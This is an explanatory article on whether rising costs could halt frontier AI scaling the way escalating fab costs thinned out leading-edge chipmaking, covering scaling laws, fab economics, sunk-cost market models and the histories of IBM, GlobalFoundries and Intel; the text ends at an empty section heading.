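# Could rising costs halt frontier AI scaling, as they reshaped chipmaking?

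## What is being compared: chip factories and frontier AI models

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google train them on large numbers of specialised chips, and the cost has risen steeply with each generation of models. Chip factories had earlier become much more expensive with each generation too. Chips kept improving, but the number of companies able to make the most advanced ones fell to about three. People who wonder how long AI developers can keep paying therefore tend to compare AI to chipmaking. How well the comparison holds depends on what the money buys in each industry.

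### Fabs, nodes and two laws

A chip factory, or fab, makes chips on wafers, which are thin discs of silicon. Production takes place in a cleanroom because a speck of dust can ruin a circuit. Machines coat the wafer with a thin film, project a pattern onto it with light (lithography), etch the pattern into the film and fire atoms of other elements into the silicon. They repeat these steps layer by layer until the wafer holds many finished chips, each with its transistors (the tiny switches that do the computing) wired together. A node is one generation of this technology. Nodes have labels in nanometres, such as 28 nm, 7 nm and 3 nm, and a smaller number means a newer node with more tightly packed transistors. The most advanced node in volume production is called the leading edge.

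Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, saw from a handful of data points that the number was doubling every year, and he projected that rate to 1975. The industry kept to it. Moore (1995), in *Lithography and the Future of Moore's Law*, explained why he then halved the rate. Some of the gain had come from larger chips and finer features, but about half had come from what he called "cleverness", much of it squeezing out unused space. By 1975 the densest chips had no unused space left, so the law first slowed for a technical reason unrelated to cost.

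Rock's law is the observation that the cost of a leading-edge fab doubles about every four years. According to the economics blog Conversable Economist, Moore credited it to Arthur Rock, a member of Intel's board. *From Moore's Law to Market Rivalry*, a 2025 white paper from the International Center for Law & Economics, puts the cost of a new leading-edge fab in the United States at $10–20 billion or more, compared with a few million dollars in the late 1960s.

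Moore's law and Rock's law together are less alarming than Rock's law alone. Over four years, the number of transistors on a chip quadruples while the cost of a fab doubles, so a fab that produces the same number of chips costs half as much per transistor. Over twenty years, the number of transistors per chip grows about 1,000-fold and the cost of a fab about 32-fold. Customers kept getting more for their money, even as manufacturers faced ever higher costs to build a fab. Those costs worried Moore in 1995. They were rising exponentially and revenues could not keep pace for long, so he expected the industry to move more slowly than its engineers would like "because we cannot afford it".

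Many chip companies stopped paying for their own factories and became fabless, meaning that they design chips but own no factory. They pay foundries, which make chips to other firms' designs. Nvidia, the best-known designer of AI chips, is fabless, and Taiwan's TSMC is a foundry.

### Training a frontier model

A model of this kind is a very large set of numbers, called parameters, which are adjusted during training. In pretraining, a program feeds the model an enormous amount of text, split into tokens (words or pieces of words), and adjusts the parameters so that the model gets better at predicting each next token. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, treats the field's other techniques as mostly ways of harnessing the intelligence that comes from pretraining.

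Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The model receives the first three words and assigns a probability to "chocolate". The loss for that token is the negative natural logarithm of that probability, and the pretraining loss is the average over all tokens in the test text. A token given a probability of one half has a loss of 0.69, and a token given one tenth has a loss of 2.30, so a lower loss means better predictions.

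Reinforcement learning follows pretraining. The model attempts tasks, such as maths or programming problems, a grader scores the attempts, and training makes the behaviour that scored well more likely. According to Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's models learn at this stage to solve science problems, write code and be helpful and honest assistants, among other things. The pretraining loss doesn't measure these gains, which can be large. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, points to two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, interprets OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 as coming almost entirely from training after the pretraining stage, with pretraining picking up again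 only from GPT-5.3.

Those gains at first seemed to require little extra computing. *Three issues undermining compute based AI policies*, a 2025 essay from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, compares GPT-4o with o1, an earlier reasoning model. The score on GPQA Diamond, a test of hard science questions, rose from 48% to 77%, with extra training that probably took less than a tenth of the computing used for pretraining. (This is an informed guess, because OpenAI had not published the amount or said whether o1 was built from GPT-4o.) But computing for this kind of training was then growing about tenfold every three to five months, while computing for pretraining grew four- or fivefold a year. At those rates, reinforcement learning would soon stop being a small share of the total, so training compute, meaning all the computing that goes into one model, has to include it.

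### What more compute buys

Computation is measured in FLOP, and one FLOP is one arithmetic operation. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) gave a rule of thumb that pretraining takes about six FLOP per parameter for each token. Two are used to make the prediction and four to work out how to correct the parameters. A model with 1.5 billion parameters, the largest size in their study of how loss changes with model size, would need roughly 2 × 10^20 FLOP to read 23 billion tokens once. Training a model with ten times the parameters on ten times the text would take a hundred times as many FLOP.

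They also found that loss falls in a regular way as compute grows, and this regularity is a scaling law. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the general form:

L(C) = L∞ + A × C^(−α)

Here L is the loss and C the compute. L∞ is a floor that no amount of compute gets below, A is a constant, and the exponent α sets how quickly the loss approaches the floor. Kaplan and colleagues fitted a simpler version without the floor and found an exponent of about 0.05. At that value, ten times the compute multiplies the loss by 10^(−0.05), or 0.89, a cut of about 11%. Each further 11% cut takes another tenfold increase, so halving the loss takes about a million times as much compute.

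The table applies that exponent to an imaginary model that starts with a loss of 2.30. At that loss, the model's predictions of the next token are, on average, as uncertain as a choice among ten equally likely tokens.

| Training compute | Loss | Equally likely choices |
|---|---|---|
| Starting amount | 2.30 | 10 |
| 10 times | 2.05 | 7.8 |
| 100 times | 1.83 | 6.2 |
| 1,000 times | 1.63 | 5.1 |

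These numbers are fitted to experiments, and nobody has derived them from first principles. The exponent varies between settings, but the pattern has lasted. *Scaling Beyond Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) again reports an approximate power law for standard models, which predict text one token at a time. Where the loss has a floor, the 11% applies only to the part above it, so later steps reduce the loss by even less.

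Moore's law describes a trend over time and does not specify how much anyone must spend to get the next doubling. A scaling law does relate spending to improvement, and the return appears worse than in chipmaking. Chip buyers got four times the transistors from a factory at twice the cost, while an AI developer pays ten times as much for an 11% lower loss. But customers don't pay for lower loss itself. Raschka notes that loss measures next-token prediction and not success at tasks, although the two have tracked each other surprisingly well. A modest drop in loss may separate a model that fails at a job from one that does it, and no formula gives the loss at which a particular ability appears. The cost of the next step is therefore much easier to forecast than its value.

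### Three costs that go by one name

The cost of a frontier model can mean the cost of its final training run, the developer's annual spending on research and development, or the cost of the data centres used for both. These amounts differ enormously, and comparing one with another causes much confusion.

Analysts usually estimate the cost of the final training run as the share of the hardware's cost that the run uses up, plus energy. If a developer buys $4 billion of chips that last four years, and uses half of them for three months to train a model, the training cost is $125 million before energy. But the developer still has to raise the full $4 billion first, or rent the chips from a company that has already bought them.

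Yearly research and development spending covers salaries, data and all the training runs that do not end in a product. Many of these runs are small. Kaplan and colleagues trained models ranging from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion to find their scaling curves, and developers run similar tests before they commit to a large run. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says that the data, specialised labour and computing for a leading system now cost hundreds of millions of dollars, a sum that combines the final run with some of these other expenses.

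Data centres are capital expenditure, money spent on assets that last for years. One data centre can train several models in turn and also run finished models for paying customers. In that respect, it is AI's closest equivalent to a fab. A training run is more like designing a single chip, because the developer pays for it once, before the first sale, and can then sell the result many times.

### The comparison as its proponents make it

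Gary Grossman, who leads AI work at the communications firm Edelman, made this comparison in a 2024 guest article for VentureBeat. He wrote that most semiconductor companies designed and built their own chips in the late twentieth century. As Moore's law advanced, each generation of equipment and factories cost more, and companies began to outsource manufacturing. AMD decided to spin off its factories in 2008, and by 2024 only TSMC, Intel and Samsung were building state-of-the-art ones. Each generation of frontier models has more parameters and training data, so costs rise there too, and Grossman expected that only the largest technology companies and their partners could keep building them.

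The article extends the parallel to cheaper products. A computer's main processor may come from the newest node, but the memory and networking chips around it often do not need to. Similarly, a small model trained on one company's documents can do plenty of useful work without being near the frontier. Grossman worried about a narrower field with fewer ideas, and the proposed remedy was support for small models and open-source projects.

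This is reasonable as an account of direction, but its arithmetic is looser because it compares the cost of a factory ($20 billion) with that of a single training run (approaching $200 million). The comparison also has two weaknesses that better accounting would not fix. First, a trained model is a file that costs almost nothing to copy, and a developer can also train a smaller model to imitate it. Epoch AI reports that DistilBERT, an early example, achieved 97% of the original's capabilities using 3% of its training compute. Second, training methods improve fast. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) shows OpenAI's loss falling about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025, a change that would be hard to achieve with bigger runs alone.

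### Stopping, slowing and thinning out

If the proponents are right about costs, three different things could follow, and arguments on the subject often shift from one to another. Progress could stop, so that no developer trains a model better than the best existing one. It could slow, with better models arriving later or in smaller steps. Or it could continue at its old pace with fewer firms taking part.

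Moore expected a slowdown in chips. The VentureBeat article forecasts fewer firms in AI and largely assumes further progress. Cost alone is less likely to cause a full stop than either of these outcomes, because a stop requires that nobody, including governments, can pay for the next step and that better methods fail to make it cheaper.

The same news can seem to support any of them. When a company stops training frontier models, the field has one fewer firm, but the others haven't necessarily slowed, and they might even speed up if they pick up its customers and staff. ICLE makes a stronger claim about chips, that concentration helped progress, because a foundry pools orders from many designers, keeps its expensive machines busy and spreads its research costs over all those customers. On that view, having fewer manufacturers helped the industry keep affording the next node. Progress can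 also slow while the number of firms falls, and chipmaking has arguably had some of each.

The two industries are also directly connected, because AI runs on chips. Nvidia and other fabless firms design the processors, foundries make them at or near the leading edge, and the price of a FLOP includes part of the cost of the fab. If rising fab costs slow the improvement of chips, the next tenfold increase in training compute has to come from using more chips and electricity instead of better chips, so developers' costs rise faster. Orders for AI chips, in turn, help pay for new fabs.

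## How chipmaking paid for ever dearer factories

### From $4 million to $22.6 billion

When Intel started making chips in 1968, $3 million was enough to equip its first factory and develop its first products and processes, Moore (1996) recalled in *Nanometers and Gigabucks*. The trade site SemiWiki puts the cost of a typical chip factory in the late 1960s and early 1970s at about $4 million. By 1996, a single production machine cost more than $3 million. A reasonably efficient factory for the newest node, 350 nm, cost about $1.5 billion, most of it for equipment.

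Thirty years later the newest plans are for 2 nm. In November 2026 TSMC applied for tax relief on a possible $22.6 billion plant in Texas, with tools and equipment accounting for $14 billion of the total (Downing, 2026, *TSMC’s $22.6 billion Texas plan wouldn’t make 2nm-or-better chips until 2031*). The application covers one fab, which TSMC had not yet made a final decision to build (黃, 2026, *台積電德州設廠細節曝！擬斥資226億美元搶攻2奈米及更先進製程 減稅成關鍵*). The price is in line with the company's other plans. *TSMC commits another $100 billion to Arizona* (James, 2026) reported in July that the $100 billion is to pay for at least four more 2 nm fabs, plus plants that package finished chips. That works out at no more than $25 billion per fab.

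Much of the increase comes from the machines. Moore wrote in the 1995 lithography paper that almost any piece of equipment in the factory cost about $12,000 in 1968. A lithography machine for the 250 nm node cost about $7 million, more than 500 times as much, and handled roughly the same number of wafers an hour. The wafers had sixteen times the area by then, which made up for only a small part of the difference. Today's most advanced machines use extreme ultraviolet light, which can print finer patterns because its wavelength is 13.5 nm, compared with 193 nm for the light used before. The Fab's *Running Faster?*, a chapter of an unsigned online history of the industry, puts the price of one such machine at around $180 million and the number in a fully equipped fab at ten to twenty.

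The same history gives rough costs for the 28 nm fabs of the early 2010s and the cost that TSMC's founder, Morris Chang, forecast in 2017 for a 3 nm fab. The table compares these figures with what Rock's law would predict, starting from $4 million in 1970.

| Year | Fab | Reported cost | Rock's law | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1970 | Typical new fab | $4 million | $4 million | SemiWiki |
| 1996 | 350 nm | $1.5 billion | $0.4 billion | Moore |
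| About 2012 | 28 nm | $3–5 billion | $6 billion | The Fab |
| 2017 | 3 nm (forecast) | $20 billion | $14 billion | The Fab |
| 2026 | 2 nm (planned) | $22.6 billion | $66 billion | Downing |

Rock's law, that the cost of a fab doubles every four years, implies growth of about 19% a year. The actual rate from 1970 to 2026 was about 17%, or a doubling every four and a half years, so the law fits the whole period fairly well, but it doesn't capture the slowdown after 1996. The cost doubled about every three years until then and has taken nearly eight years to double since, even with a burst of growth in the 2010s as chipmakers prepared for extreme ultraviolet machines.

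These prices are not directly comparable. Intel was a start-up when it built its first fab, and some of the rise before 1996 must have come from building bigger plants. Inflation also accounts for part of the rise. SemiWiki converts the early $4 million to about $31 million in 2024 dollars, and on that basis the doubling time since 1970 is closer to six years.

### How a dearer fab can make a cheaper transistor

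Suppose a $20 billion fab turns out 30,000 wafers a month for five years. That is 1.8 million wafers, so the building and its tools add about $11,000 to the cost of each one. If orders fill only half the capacity, they add $22,000. Materials, power and wages come on top. What matters to the customer is how many working transistors come off the wafer for that money:

cost per transistor = cost per wafer / (transistors per wafer × yield)

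Yield is the share of chips on a wafer that work. The table compares an imaginary old node with two possible successors. In both successors, a wafer costs 50% more than in the old node.

| Node | Cost per wafer | Transistors per wafer | Yield | Cost per billion working transistors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old | $10,000 | 10 trillion | 80% | $1.25 |
| New, density doubles | $15,000 | 20 trillion | 80% | $0.94 |
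| New, density rises 30% | $15,000 | 13 trillion | 80% | $1.44 |

If a wafer costs 50% more but transistor density doubles, each transistor gets 25% cheaper. If density rises by only 30%, each transistor gets 15% more expensive. Density must rise by 50% to break even. Low yield can also cancel the saving from doubled density. If only 60% of the chips on that node work, a billion working transistors cost $1.25, the same as before.

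For a long time, yield was a large source of savings. In the 1996 talk, Moore gave the example of a wafer that cost about $3,000 to process and was divided into square chips 0.7 inches on a side. With one defect per square centimetre, about the worst a company could have and survive, only about three chips on the wafer worked, so each cost $1,000. With a tenth as many defects, about 70 worked, and each cost $43. Cleaner processing alone could cut the cost of a working chip by a factor of more than twenty.

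Shrinking a chip also improved it. Intel made its Pentium processor on three successive nodes, and each new version had about half the area of the one before. The last version ran twice as fast as the first and used a third of the power. Customers had good reasons to buy the new version even if they didn't care what a transistor cost.

The formula leaves out the cost of designing the chip, which the maker pays once, however many chips it sells. Moore's example was a processor that cost $200 million to design and sold 200,000 copies, so design added $1,000 to the cost of each. Advanced fabs therefore suited products that sold in the millions, such as PC processors and memory.

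### Forecasts that money would run out first

In 1995, Moore warned that fabs under construction would each cost more than $2 billion, and he expected work on the first $3 billion plant to start by 1998. He saw little room left to offset the expense by improving yields or keeping machines busier. He also argued that sales could not keep up with these costs. By his estimate, the chip industry made up about 0.1% of world output in 1986 and, on its existing trend, would reach 1% by about 2005 and 10% by about 2025. He would have been surprised to see it go much above 1%, because even the car industry had not come close to that.

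In the 1996 talk, Moore was calmer about the next few years. He estimated that making the chips for 100 million personal computers a year would take about 40 fabs, costing about $60 billion in total, but chipmakers had invested $35 billion in 1995 alone and planned to spend $40–50 billion a year. As a rule of thumb, each extra dollar of capital had to bring in about a dollar of extra revenue, and forecasters expected yearly sales to keep rising by around $30 billion or more. That growth was close enough to the planned investment to keep investors interested, although Moore still worried more about economic limits than technical ones.

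The chip industry analysts G. Dan Hutcheson and his father Jerry addressed the same problem in Scientific American's *Technology and Economics in the Semiconductor Industry* (1996). Pountain's column *Idealog 18* (1996), written soon afterwards, summarised their argument that engineers would always find a way around the physics, but that each solution would cost more than the last. The Hutchesons said fab costs doubled every three years, which was faster than Rock's law and close to the actual rate up to then. They compared chipmaking mainly to aviation. Aircraft became faster, bigger and cheaper to fly for decades, until the Boeing 747 and Concorde reached the limits of size and speed around 1970. Larger and faster aircraft were possible but unprofitable, so manufacturers turned to efficiency, comfort and lower noise.

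According to CUUG's *The End of Moore's Law*, a summary of the article in the newsletter of a Canadian Unix users' group, the Hutchesons thought that by the early 2000s it might take a consortium of all the industry's giants to build one factory, but they did not expect a "screeching halt". Dan Hutcheson later gave a different account of the article in Chip History's *When the death of Moore’s Law was greatly exaggerated*. He wrote that the magazine had asked for the case that Moore's law would continue, and that fabs had since become ten times as expensive without running into an economic barrier. This is a generous reading of an article whose subtitle warned that "the days of runaway growth may be numbered". But its most serious warning, that business models would change, applied only if the cost per bit of memory began to rise permanently. Hutcheson wrote that this still had not happened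 two decades later.

The shared factory did not happen either, partly because fab costs stopped doubling every three years. If they had kept doubling at that rate from $1.5 billion in 1996, a new fab would now cost about $1.5 trillion.

The other reason is that sales kept growing. The National Academies' *Measuring and Sustaining the New Economy* (2002) reports that worldwide chip sales rose from about $4.4 billion in 1975 to about $141 billion in 1995. That is a 32-fold increase, or a doubling every four years, the same rate as in Rock's law. Cheaper transistors made this growth possible by creating new uses for chips. As transistor prices fell, buyers bought computers, and later phones, that needed more transistors, so their spending did not fall with the price.

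Moore was right that growth would slow. The Semiconductor Industry Association put worldwide chip sales in 2024 at about $628 billion, a little over half a percent of world output. That is more than four times sales in 1995, but growth of only about 5% a year, and fab costs rose faster. One new fab cost about 1% of the industry's yearly sales in the mid-1990s, while the Texas plant would cost 3% to 4% of 2024 sales.

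The industry could still pay for new fabs, but each one took a larger share of its income, and fewer companies could afford to build one. TSMC, one of the companies that remain, typically puts 30–50% of its revenue into capital expenditure, according to Conversable Economist. James says that spending could reach $64 billion in 2026, nearly twice what the entire industry invested in 1995 (not adjusted for inflation).

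### What slowed after 2005

The first thing to go was the free gain in speed and power, and it had little to do with the price of fabs. In 1974 Robert Dennard and colleagues at IBM had worked out how to shrink a transistor without making the chip hotter. The power that a transistor uses when it switches is roughly

power = capacitance × voltage² × frequency

If every dimension of a transistor shrinks to 0.7 of its former size, its area halves and its capacitance (the charge it has to move for each volt) also falls to 0.7 of its former value. If designers cut the voltage to 0.7 as well, they can raise the switching frequency by a factor of 1.4 and still halve the power per transistor. A chip of the same size can then hold twice as many transistors, each running faster, and give off no more heat than before.

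All this depends on cutting the voltage. Moore noted in 1996 that chips had run at five volts for decades and 3.3 volts was becoming normal. Engineers expected reductions to stop being useful at around one volt, which proved about right. At very low voltages a transistor leaks current even when it is off, and the leakage wastes the power that the lower voltage saves. If the voltage stays fixed in the example, each transistor uses as much power as before on half the area, so the chip gives off twice the heat. Wikipedia's *Moore's law* dates the end of Dennard scaling to the mid-2000s. From then on, designers mostly held clock speeds at a few billion cycles a second and used the extra transistors to put several processors on one chip.

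Cost did stop the move to 450 mm wafers, although nothing in physics ruled them out. Most machines in a fab handle one wafer at a time or in fixed batches, so a larger wafer yields more chips for a similar amount of work. Chipmakers had already moved from wafers 200 mm across to 300 mm, which have 2.25 times the area, and going to 450 mm would have multiplied the area by 2.25 again. In 2008 Intel, Samsung and TSMC agreed to aim for a first production line by 2012. But the toolmakers would have had to redesign nearly every machine at their own expense, for a few customers who would then need fewer machines. Larger wafers would have helped lithography least, because a lithography machine exposes a wafer patch by patch and takes longer over a larger one. ASML, the main maker of these machines, paused its 450 mm work in 2013, and the companies' joint programme wound down a few years later.

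The most disputed change is in the cost of a transistor. 3DTested's *Chips aren't getting cheaper to make* reports an analysis by Milind Shah of Google, who compared the cost of 100 million gates (small groups of transistors that perform one logical operation) at successive nodes. Each new node used to cut the cost by about 30%. According to Shah, these reductions stopped at 28 nm, which TSMC brought into mass production around 2012, and the cost has been flat or slightly higher since. Creative Strategies' *Foundry Economics in the AI Age* gives a somewhat different history, in which the cost fell only marginally for years and did not begin to rise until TSMC's newest nodes, N2 (2 nm) and A16.

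A change in how chipmakers printed patterns is a plausible mechanism for both accounts. Before extreme ultraviolet machines were ready, chipmakers printed features much finer than the wavelength of their light by splitting a pattern into two, three or four exposures. Every exposure takes machine time and can introduce defects, so the extra steps made the cost per wafer rise faster than before and tended to lower yield. Extreme ultraviolet machines need fewer exposures, but each machine costs far more.

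Manufacturers have disputed the claim. Intel told investors in 2017 that its cost per transistor was still falling because it packed in more transistors at each node than its rivals did, which more than offset the rising cost of wafers. But the 10 nm node central to that argument came about three years late. Hutcheson's point about cost per bit doesn't settle the dispute either, because it concerns memory, where manufacturers can stack storage cells in many layers. Shah's figures are for logic, the circuits that do the calculating.

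Prices at the newest node suggest that the sceptics are right for now. The Fab gives about $20,000 for a 3 nm wafer from TSMC and more than $30,000 for a 2 nm one, a rise of at least half. TSMC has said that density increases by about 15% for a typical chip, so if yields are equal, a transistor costs the customer about 30% more at 2 nm. But these prices include TSMC's profit at a time when AI companies are competing for its output, so its own cost per transistor may have risen by less, or not at all. The evidence that the old 30% reductions have ended is much stronger than the evidence that costs are now rising.

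Progress also took more and more research. Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb estimated in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020) that keeping up Moore's law took more than 18 times as many researchers as it had in the early 1970s. They calculated the number of researchers by dividing the relevant research spending of chip companies and equipment makers by the wage of a highly skilled worker. They assumed that transistors per chip grew by a steady 35% a year, so the extra research only kept the growth rate constant. Research productivity, the growth obtained per researcher, fell by about 7% a year, halving roughly every ten years. Some of that research produced lower power use, better reliability or new kinds of chip, which a count of transistors misses. The true decline may therefore be smaller, though it would have to be very much smaller to change the conclusion.

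### Density, price and performance

Transistor density kept increasing, but more slowly. Nvidia's largest chip of 2012, at 28 nm, had about 13 million transistors per square millimetre. Its H100, an AI chip from 2022, had about 98 million, a doubling every 3.4 years. Doubling every two years would have taken density to more than 400 million. Brian Krzanich, then Intel's chief executive, blamed technical challenges for the slower pace and, as Wikipedia notes, cited Moore's 1975 revision as a precedent. Technical difficulty is hard to separate from cost here, because engineering problems often raise costs. For example, manufacturers may need several exposures to print a pattern that one exposure cannot.

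The fall in transistor prices slowed more. Moore estimated in 1996 that integrated circuits had cut the price of a transistor more than a millionfold since the late 1950s. If Shah is right, the price of a logic transistor has barely fallen since the 28 nm generation, so buyers of denser chips have mostly paid for the extra transistors. Rising fab costs are a direct cause, because they raise the cost of every wafer.

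Performance gains in ordinary processors slowed most of all. By Moore's figures, a personal computer cost $225 in 1991 for each million instructions it could carry out per second, and $11 in 1995. John Hennessy and David Patterson, in their textbook *Computer Architecture*, found that the speed of a single processor rose by about 52% a year from 1986 to 2003 but by only about 3.5% a year after 2015. Speed doubles in 20 months at the first rate and in 20 years at the second. Heat explains more of this slowdown than money does, since a fab at half the price would still have made transistors that ran too hot.

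Chips that do thousands of calculations in parallel, including those that train AI models, were less affected when transistors stopped getting faster, because they can still make use of more transistors. But if transistors no longer get cheaper, a chip with twice as many costs about twice as much to make.

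## Why most chipmakers left the leading edge

### The sales that a new node needs

A chipmaker pays most of the cost of a new node before it sells any wafers from it. It has to develop the process and then build and equip a fab, and most of that money is a sunk cost, meaning the company cannot recover it if it later leaves the market. Each wafer sells for more than its running costs, such as materials, power and wages, and the company has to sell enough wafers for that margin to cover what it spent upfront.

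Suppose a node costs $5 billion up front and each wafer brings in $5,000 above running costs. The company breaks even at one million wafers, or about 17,000 a month for five years. The next node costs $10 billion. Its chips are better, so each wafer brings in $6,000 above running costs, but break-even rises to about 28,000 wafers a month. Over five years, a company with orders for 20,000 a month would make $1 billion on the old node but lose $2.8 billion on the new one. It can't simply raise its prices, because a rival with twice the orders spreads the same fixed cost over twice as many wafers and can undercut it.

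Staying on the old node is the sensible choice for this company. Its fab is already paid for, so even if competition halves the margin to $2,500 a wafer, another five years of production bring in $3 billion with little new investment. According to ICLE, the Taiwanese foundry UMC ran a profitable business on older nodes for years. Customers who need the newer node take their orders to the larger rivals, which helps those rivals afford the node after that.

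In practice the decision is harder, because a company has to make it three or four years before it knows what orders it will get.

### How many firms a market can hold

The economist John Sutton, in *Sunk Costs and Market Structure* (1991), worked out how sunk costs limit the number of firms in an industry. Ford and Stern (2011), in *Endogenous Sunk Cost, Quality Competition and Welfare*, give the simplest version of the result:

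N = √(S / σ)

N is the number of firms, S is customers' total spending and σ is the sunk cost each firm pays to enter. The formula assumes that the firms are identical and that customers spend the same total whatever the price. Each firm then gets S/N in sales. It keeps 1/N of that as its margin over running costs, or S/N², because prices are higher when there are fewer competitors. New firms enter until this margin only just covers the sunk cost.

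| Customers' spending over the life of a node | Sunk cost per firm | Firms the market can support |
|---|---|---|
| $100 billion | $4 billion | 5 |
| $100 billion | $16 billion | 2 |
| $400 billion | $16 billion | 5 |

If five firms split $100 billion of customer spending equally, each sells $20 billion and keeps a fifth of that, which just covers its sunk cost of $4 billion. If the sunk cost quadruples to $16 billion, the market can support only two firms, earning $25 billion each, because three would earn about $11 billion each and lose money. If customer spending quadruples too, all five can stay.

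In this version, technology alone sets the sunk cost, so a growing market makes room for more firms. Sutton was more interested in endogenous sunk costs, which firms choose to take on to attract customers, such as spending on research or advertising. A firm gains more from having the best product in a bigger market, so firms spend more and the cost of competing rises along with sales. In Ford and Stern's example, a market of 1,000 units supports about three firms. If the market grew to 10,000 units and the sunk cost stayed fixed, it would support almost ten firms, but if firms could outspend one another on quality, it would still support fewer than three.

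Chipmaking has both kinds of sunk cost. Physics and the price of machines largely set the cost of a fab for a given node, but each company chooses how soon to start work on the next one, and customers such as Apple and Nvidia favour the first to reach it. Competing this way drives out rivals only where customers want the same thing. Many chips for cars, radios and power supplies gain little from the newest node, so companies behind the leaders could still make money.

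### From 25 manufacturers to three

*The Decline of Computers as a General Purpose Technology* (Thompson and Spanuth, 2021) counts 25 manufacturers with a leading-edge fab in 2002–03, when the newest node was 130 nm. Texas Instruments announced in 2007 that it would leave development of its newest digital processes to foundries, and the Japanese chipmakers Fujitsu and Renesas turned to foundries for 28 nm a few years later. By 2014–16, four manufacturers remained at 14 and 16 nm: Intel, TSMC, Samsung and GlobalFoundries. In 2018 GlobalFoundries announced it was giving up on 7 nm, which left three.

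The count of three includes only firms at or near the leading edge. It leaves out UMC and China's SMIC, which were years behind the leaders. UMC began making 14 nm chips in 2017. SMIC has made chips at roughly the 7 nm level since about 2022, without the extreme ultraviolet machines that export controls prevent it from buying.

Thompson and Spanuth attribute the decline to fixed costs that rose faster than sales. Fixed costs at the leading edge, including process development, rose about 13% a year from 2001 to 2014, while the chip market grew about 5% a year. If the firms shared the market equally, the drop from 25 firms to four would have increased each remaining firm's share by about 14% a year. Together with market growth, that would have more than covered the rise in costs.

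Over fourteen years at those rates, fixed costs rise about 5.5-fold and total sales double. To keep fixed costs at the same share of each firm's sales, the number of firms would have had to fall from 25 to about nine. Sutton's simple formula, which allows for wider margins as competitors leave, gives about 15. Rising costs therefore explain part of the fall to four, but probably not all of it. Competition to be first, which the formula leaves out, would push the number lower. Foundries also let a company close its own leading-edge line, buy wafers from TSMC and go on selling its chips, so many firms left manufacturing well before it threatened to bankrupt them.

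Thompson and Spanuth acknowledge that the equal shares are a simplification. Intel already had a dominant share, so it had less to gain when other firms left. Over about a decade, its fixed costs rose from 60% of its variable costs to more than 100%, even though it released new nodes less often.

### IBM, GlobalFoundries and Intel

IBM made advanced processors mainly for its own servers and did not sell enough of them to fill a modern fab. Its chip business lost about $700 million in 2013 on sales of about $1.4 billion. In October 2014 IBM agreed to pay GlobalFoundries $1.5 billion over three years to take the business, including working fabs in New York and Vermont. In return, GlobalFoundries was to supply IBM's server chips for ten years, down to 10 nm. IBM could not recover the money it had already spent on the fabs, but the deal let it avoid the business's future losses and the cost of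 each new node.

GlobalFoundries began as fabs that AMD spun off with money from Abu Dhabi. When it stopped work on 7 nm in August 2018, it said the technical work was on schedule and the reasons were financial. ICLE likewise attributes the decision to an investment risk too high for the likely returns. AMD moved its 7 nm orders to TSMC. IBM turned to Samsung and later sued GlobalFoundries for $2.5 billion over their supply agreement; they settled in 2025. GlobalFoundries concentrated on older and more specialised processes. In 2022, helped by a worldwide chip shortage, it earned more than $1.4 billion after years of losses.

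Unlike IBM, Intel had a product that sold in enormous numbers. For decades its PC and server processors filled its fabs without outside customers. In July 2025 its management said this would no longer be enough, in remarks quoted in Futurum Group's *Intel Q2 FY 2025 Results Beat on Revenue* (2025). Management said Intel's own products could earn a reasonable return on every node up to 18A, its newest (the A stands for angstroms, or tenths of a nanometre), but the next node, 14A, had a higher capital cost and would also need "a meaningful external customer".

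Intel had no such customer. In a quarterly filing covered in CRN's *Intel's Earnings Bombshell*, Intel said it had been "unsuccessful to date" in winning any significant outside business for its foundry, and warned that it might pause or abandon its 14A node and the nodes after it. Lip-Bu Tan, the chief executive, wrote in a memo quoted in Reuters' *Intel's foundry future depends on securing a customer for next-gen chipmaking tech* (2025) that spending on 14A would depend on "confirmed customer commitments". GlobalFoundries had made much the same calculation seven years earlier.

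In August 2025 the United States government took a stake of about 10% in Intel for $8.9 billion, most of it from grants it had promised the company but not yet paid. It also received the right to buy another 5% if Intel ever ceased to own at least 51% of its foundry business, so leaving manufacturing could dilute Intel's other shareholders. SoftBank and Nvidia also invested in Intel.

By late 2026 Intel was in a much better position, largely because of AI. It had cancelled fabs in three countries and then run out of capacity (James, 2026, *Intel's fab roadmap examined*). Its data-centre business grew 78% in a year, the fastest growth in 15 years, according to Xinhua's *Intel Q3 revenue rises 21 pct, net income falls 18 pct* (2026). The foundry had revenue of $6.7 billion for the quarter, including payments from Intel's other divisions. *Intel slashes 18A costs by 40% as foundry posts US$1.9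 billion loss* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that the foundry was still losing money despite the large cut in costs.

On November 18 Tan announced the first outside customer for 18A, without naming it. The customer will use an improved version called 18A-P. The Japanese designer Socionext had said in August that it would use the same process, and Intel did not explain how the new deal differed (Stan, 2026, *Intel signs its first outside 18A customer*). Tan also gave a yield of 70%, without saying how Intel measured it. Intel has not disclosed the size of the order (Rojas, 2026, *Intel signs first outside customer for its 18A chip process*), so it is unclear how much of a fab it would fill.

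The 2025 warning was about 14A, for which commitments are weaker. In September, TechSpot's *Amazon, Apple, AMD, Google, Tesla, Microsoft, Nvidia, and Qualcomm are all reportedly* (2026) listed eight large chip buyers reportedly evaluating the node, but none of them is committed to an order by doing so. The firmest known plan is Terafab, Elon Musk's proposed chip complex in Texas. HardverFokusz.hu's *Az Intel és Elon Musk közös Terafabot épít* (2026) describes an arrangement in which Terafab will license 14A from Intel, and Musk's team will build and run the plant. A licence would help Intel recover the cost of developing 14A, but it would not bring wafer orders to Intel's own fabs. Intel looks much less likely to leave the leading edge than it did in July 2025, though it still hasn't shown that its foundry can cover its costs.

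### How companies and governments shared the costs

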